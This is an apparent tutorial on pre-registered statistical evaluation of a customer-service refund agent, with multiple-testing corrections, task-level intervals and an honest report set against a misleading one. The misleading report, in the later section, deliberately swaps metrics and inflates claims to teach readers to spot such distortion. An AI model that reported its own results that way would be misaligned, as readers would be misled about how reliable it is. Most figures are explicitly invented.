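A program picks 60 tasks at random for development, keeping each task's five runs together. The shop's analysts read these 300 logs and find three faulty tasks. In one, the customer's story contradicts the order record.

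They use these cases to write an exclusion rule for the other 140 tasks. Two reviewers will read each task, the refund policy and the answer key, but no logs or grades. The shop will drop a task if both reviewers think that the key is wrong or that the task has no single right outcome. It will also drop a task if the test server crashed during any of its runs, which a program can detect from the error codes.

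Hiding the grades from the reviewers matters a great deal. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, simulated tests of whether a changed coding agent beats the original. When the change had no effect on any task, a pass rule fixed in advance wrongly approved it less than 2% of the time. When the analyst dropped the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, the error rate rose to 32% with 72 tasks and 41% with 200.

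The analysts also build and validate a scanner for forbidden refunds. It compares each payment with the delivery date and the policy in force, and a person reads every run it flags. The plan requires the scanner to read all five runs of every task, because software defaults can bias the results. Transect, the log-reading package from Pilditch and colleagues, analyses only the earliest successful run of a task unless the user chooses otherwise, so a search with that setting would skip many of the failed runs.

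The agent succeeded five times out of five on 39 of the 57 sound development tasks, or 68% (invented). If that rough estimate is right, the held-back tasks have only about a 50% chance of confirming the reliability claim. The shop shouldn't lower the threshold in response, because its staff can't take over any more work. It could write more tasks first, but it decides to go ahead and states the 50% chance in the plan. Nguyen likewise disclosed before one test that it had an estimated chance of about 50% of detecting a real gain of the required size.

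The shop then deposits the plan, the scanner and the list of held-back tasks with an outside registry.

### Testing several claims

Drug trials often measure several outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes ways to keep the combined risk of a false positive at 2.5%, however many outcomes a trial tests.

#### A fixed sequence

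The shop will test the capability claim first, then reliability, then readiness. Each test uses the full 2.5% limit, and the shop stops testing after the first claim that fails.

This keeps the overall risk of making a false claim to at most 2.5% without a stricter limit for each test. The shop can make a false claim only if the first false claim in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%.

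The drawback is that one early failure blocks every later test. In an FDA example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has a p-value of 0.001. The second doesn't count as significant because the sequence ended at the first. The order therefore needs a good reason. The shop has one, since it wouldn't let an agent pay refunds on its own if the agent couldn't settle common requests consistently.

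#### Holm's correction

Holm's correction has no fixed order. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that becomes less strict:

- the smallest with 0.025 / 3 = 0.0083
- the next with 0.025 / 2 = 0.0125
- the largest with 0.025

Testing stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. The method works however closely the outcomes are correlated, which is useful when all three metrics come from the same runs.

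Which method confirms more claims depends on the p-values. If all three p-values were 0.02, the fixed sequence would confirm all three claims and Holm would confirm none. If the p-values were 0.2, 0.001 and 0.001 in the planned order, the fixed sequence would confirm none and Holm would confirm two. The shop therefore names its method in the plan.

Holm's correction also has to cover every comparison the evaluator made. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies it to all pairs of models before showing any adjusted result, so that users don't correct only for the comparisons they want to report.

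#### When neither is necessary

The FDA requires an adjustment when success on any one of several main outcomes would be enough to call a drug effective, but not when the drug must succeed on all of them, because then there is only one way to pass. Requiring success on every outcome raises the chance of missing a good drug. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent outcomes, it has only a 64% chance of success on both. The FDA does not let trials make up for this by using a looser limit for each outcome.

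The shop would need neither method if each of its three questions informed a separate decision. Suppose the software team used only the capability result to decide whether to replace the old program, and the finance team used only the readiness result to decide whether to buy insurance. A false positive in one test would not affect the other team's decision, so each team could accept its own 2.5% risk. The shop would need an adjustment again if it planned to advertise whichever claims passed.

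### Results with intervals calculated by task

The reviewers reject three of the 140 held-back tasks, and a server crash rules out one more. That leaves 136 tasks and 680 runs, with these invented results:

| Successful runs out of five | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 92 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 9 |

The agent succeeded in 561 of the 680 runs, or 82.5%. To calculate the interval, the analysts first find each task's success rate, which gives 136 numbers between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of these numbers is 0.306, so:

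standard error = 0.306 / √136 = 0.0263

95% interval = 82.5% ± 1.96 × 2.63 points = 77.4% to 87.6%

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this approach and warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent. Five runs of one task share the same customer, order and policy, so the second run tells the shop less than a new task would. The same data can produce three different margins:

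| How the analyst calculates the margin | Invented result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| From variation between runs of the same task | 82.5% ± 1.9 points | These 136 tasks |
| From all 680 runs, as if they were independent | 82.5% ± 2.9 points | Neither kind of accuracy correctly |
| From variation between task averages | 82.5% ± 5.1 points | Requests like these |

The capability claim is about requests like last year's, so it needs the widest margin. If the threshold had been 79%, the shop would have wrongly confirmed the claim by using the middle row.

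The first row would suit a claim about a fixed benchmark. *BC-Bench* (2026), which also runs each task five times, reports this kind of interval, calculated from the five overall scores.

The design effect measures how much information the repeats add. *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula, in which ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task and n is the number of runs per task:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

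In the invented results, ρ is about 0.56, so the design effect is 1 + 0.56 × 4, or about 3.25. The 680 runs provide as much information about similar requests as 209 independent runs would.

Calculating by task also requires enough tasks. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of at least about 50 groups, because these methods tend to understate uncertainty with fewer. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) grouped its results by task but had only 15 tasks, each run five times. The shop's 136 tasks are well above the minimum.

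Tasks can also be related. Nguyen compared two coding agents on 128 tasks from 19 software projects, with four runs per task. The new agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs and the old one in 97. That difference was 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from rerunning the same tasks. But tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together, and an analysis by project gave a p-value of 0.04, above the required 0.025. The shop drew its tasks at random from all of last year's requests, so it can treat them as independent. If it had written ten versions of each of 20 requests, it would have had to analyze the results by request.

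#### Reliability and readiness

Each task either counts toward pass^5 or doesn't, so the analysts use a Wilson interval for the reliability claim. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations with 100 questions that standard 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and that Wilson intervals did better. A Wilson interval contains every possible true rate r for which the observed rate is within this distance of r:

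1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / number of tasks)

For r = 60% and 136 tasks, the distance is 8.2 points. The agent had a perfect record on 92 tasks, or 67.6%, which is only 7.6 points above 60%. The interval therefore includes 60%, and the claim fails by one task.

The agent paid forbidden refunds in three runs from two tasks. The analysts use an exact interval because the standard formula would give a lower limit below zero.

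The p-values below are one-sided. Each is the chance of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the true rate were equal to the threshold.

| Claim | Invented result (95% interval) | p-value | Fixed sequence | Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 82.5% (77.4–87.6%) | 0.002 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Reliability | 67.6% (59.4–74.9%) | 0.034 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
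| Readiness | 1.5% (0.2–5.2%) | 0.010 | Not tested | Confirmed |

The shop would have confirmed the readiness claim under Holm's correction, but it had registered the fixed sequence. So it can report the low rate of forbidden refunds but can't call the claim confirmed.

### The honest report

After the planned tests, an analyst compares pass^5 across 12 features of the tasks, such as the price of the item and the length of the customer's first message. One comparison looks promising. When the customer gave an order number at the start, the agent had a perfect record on 61 of 82 tasks (74%). Without one, it had a perfect record on 31 of 54 (57%). The shop's honest report, in which every figure is invented, reads:

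1. **Plan.** The shop registered its plan after reading the logs of 60 of its 200 tasks and before opening the other 140. It excluded four of the 140 under rules set in advance.
2. **Capability: confirmed.** The agent resolved 82.5% of requests correctly (95% interval 77.4% to 87.6%, calculated over 136 tasks). The threshold was 75%.
3. **Reliability: not confirmed.** The agent succeeded five times out of five on 67.6% of tasks (59.4% to 74.9%). The interval had to be entirely above 60%.
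4. **Readiness: not tested.** The plan allowed this test only if the reliability claim passed. Two of the 136 tasks led to a forbidden refund (1.5%; 0.2% to 5.2%).
5. **Unplanned finding.** After seeing the results, an analyst compared 12 features of the tasks. The agent was more often perfect when the customer gave an order number at the start (74% of tasks, against 57%). The shop needs new runs to find out whether this difference is real.
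6. **Decision.** The agent will draft refunds, and staff will check each one in full.

The wording in the third line matters because, as the FDA points out, a failed test doesn't prove there is no effect. The study may have been too small. The agent may well meet the shop's standard, but the evidence isn't strong enough to say so. Nguyen got a similar result when the new coding agent gained 4.10 points, more than the 3.45 required, but missed the p-value limit. The paper reports the gain as "not confirmed" and does not call the new agent an improvement.

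| Status of the finding | Suitable wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, passed | "The planned test confirmed that…" | "The agent is proven to…" |
| Planned, failed | "The planned test did not confirm that…" | "The agent is unreliable" or "The agent almost passed" |
| Planned, not reached | "The shop did not test this claim, because…" | "The agent also met…" |
| Unplanned | "After seeing the results, the shop noticed…" | "As expected…" |

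### The misleading report

The same logs can support a much more flattering account. These figures are also invented, but each one is a correct calculation from the shop's results:

1. The shop tested its agent in 1,000 runs under a registered plan.
2. The agent resolved 82.5% of requests correctly, with a margin of error of only 2.9 points.
3. It is also reliable. On 72% of requests it would succeed three times in a row, well above the 60% target.
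4. Only 0.4% of runs led to a forbidden refund.
5. As expected, the agent was even more dependable when customers gave an order number.
6. The agent is ready to pay refunds without staff approval.

| Line | What changed | What the reader no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report counts all 1,000 runs | The results come from 680 runs, and the analysts had used 300 others to write the rules |
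| 2 | The margin treats runs as independent | For requests like these, the margin is 5.1 points |
| 3 | pass^3 replaces pass^5, but the target stays at 60% | The planned reliability test failed |
| 4 | The rate is per run instead of per task | The shop never reached the readiness test, and the upper limit was 5.2% of tasks |
| 5 | "As expected" replaces "after seeing the results" | The finding was one of 12 comparisons |
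| 6 | The decision skips two stages | The plan allowed only drafting |

The third line distorts the result most. An agent can't score lower on pass^3 than on pass^5. With pass^3, the interval runs from 65.2% to 79.2%, so the agent appears to clear the 60% target comfortably. The shop could reasonably have chosen three runs at the start, but it set that target for five runs, to match a normal day's requests.

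A reader could detect the switch by comparing the report with the registered plan. If the shop had registered only a plan to "assess reliability", both reports would have fitted it.

The shop could also have kept pass^5 and changed which tasks it excluded. Dropping two more tasks that the agent had failed would have left the agent with 92 perfect tasks out of 134, enough to pass. Two debatable answer keys would be easy to find among 136 tasks, so the reviewers had to finish before anyone saw the grades.

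### Testing the unplanned finding

The order-number result is weaker evidence than it looks by itself, because it is one of 12 comparisons. The 95% interval for those 82 tasks runs from 64% to 83%, above the 60% threshold, and the difference between the two groups has a two-sided p-value of 0.038. But if none of the 12 features mattered and the comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a p-value that low about 37% of the time.

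The FDA doesn't require corrections for exploratory outcomes, because researchers generally don't use them to support conclusions. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, an earlier draft of the guidance said that unplanned analyses of failed trials can suggest hypotheses but "do not yield definitive results".

The finding is still worth following up, since the shop could easily ask every customer for an order number before the conversation starts. The old logs can't show whether that would help, because customers who already have the number ready may have easier requests.

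The shop can find out by writing new tasks and running each in two versions that differ only in whether the customer gives the number. It should not reuse the 136 tasks. Nguyen likewise concludes that any further test of the new coding agent needs tasks that no experiment has used.

The new plan has two claims, in a fixed sequence:

1. With an order number, the agent succeeds five times out of five on more than 60% of tasks.
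2. It does so on more tasks with the number than without it.

For the first claim, the shop should assume a true rate below the observed 74%, which is probably too high because the analyst picked it out of 12 comparisons. If the true rate is 70%, about 182 tasks would give an 80% chance of confirming the claim. For the second, suppose the agent is perfect on 20% of tasks only with the number and on 10% only without it. The shop would then need about 234 tasks for an 80% chance of confirming the claim. It could write 240 tasks, which would take 2,400 runs.

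Even that many tasks leave some uncertainty. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes running an unchanged agent twice on the same retail customer-service tasks, three days apart. The success rate was the same both times, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from about −7 to +7 points. The shop should therefore run both versions of each task in the same session and compare them task by task.

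If both claims pass, the evidence will support asking customers for the number, but only those who can find it. To test its original reliability claim again, the shop would need new tasks in their ordinary form. If the true rate is 68%, about 286 tasks would give it an 80% chance of confirming that claim.
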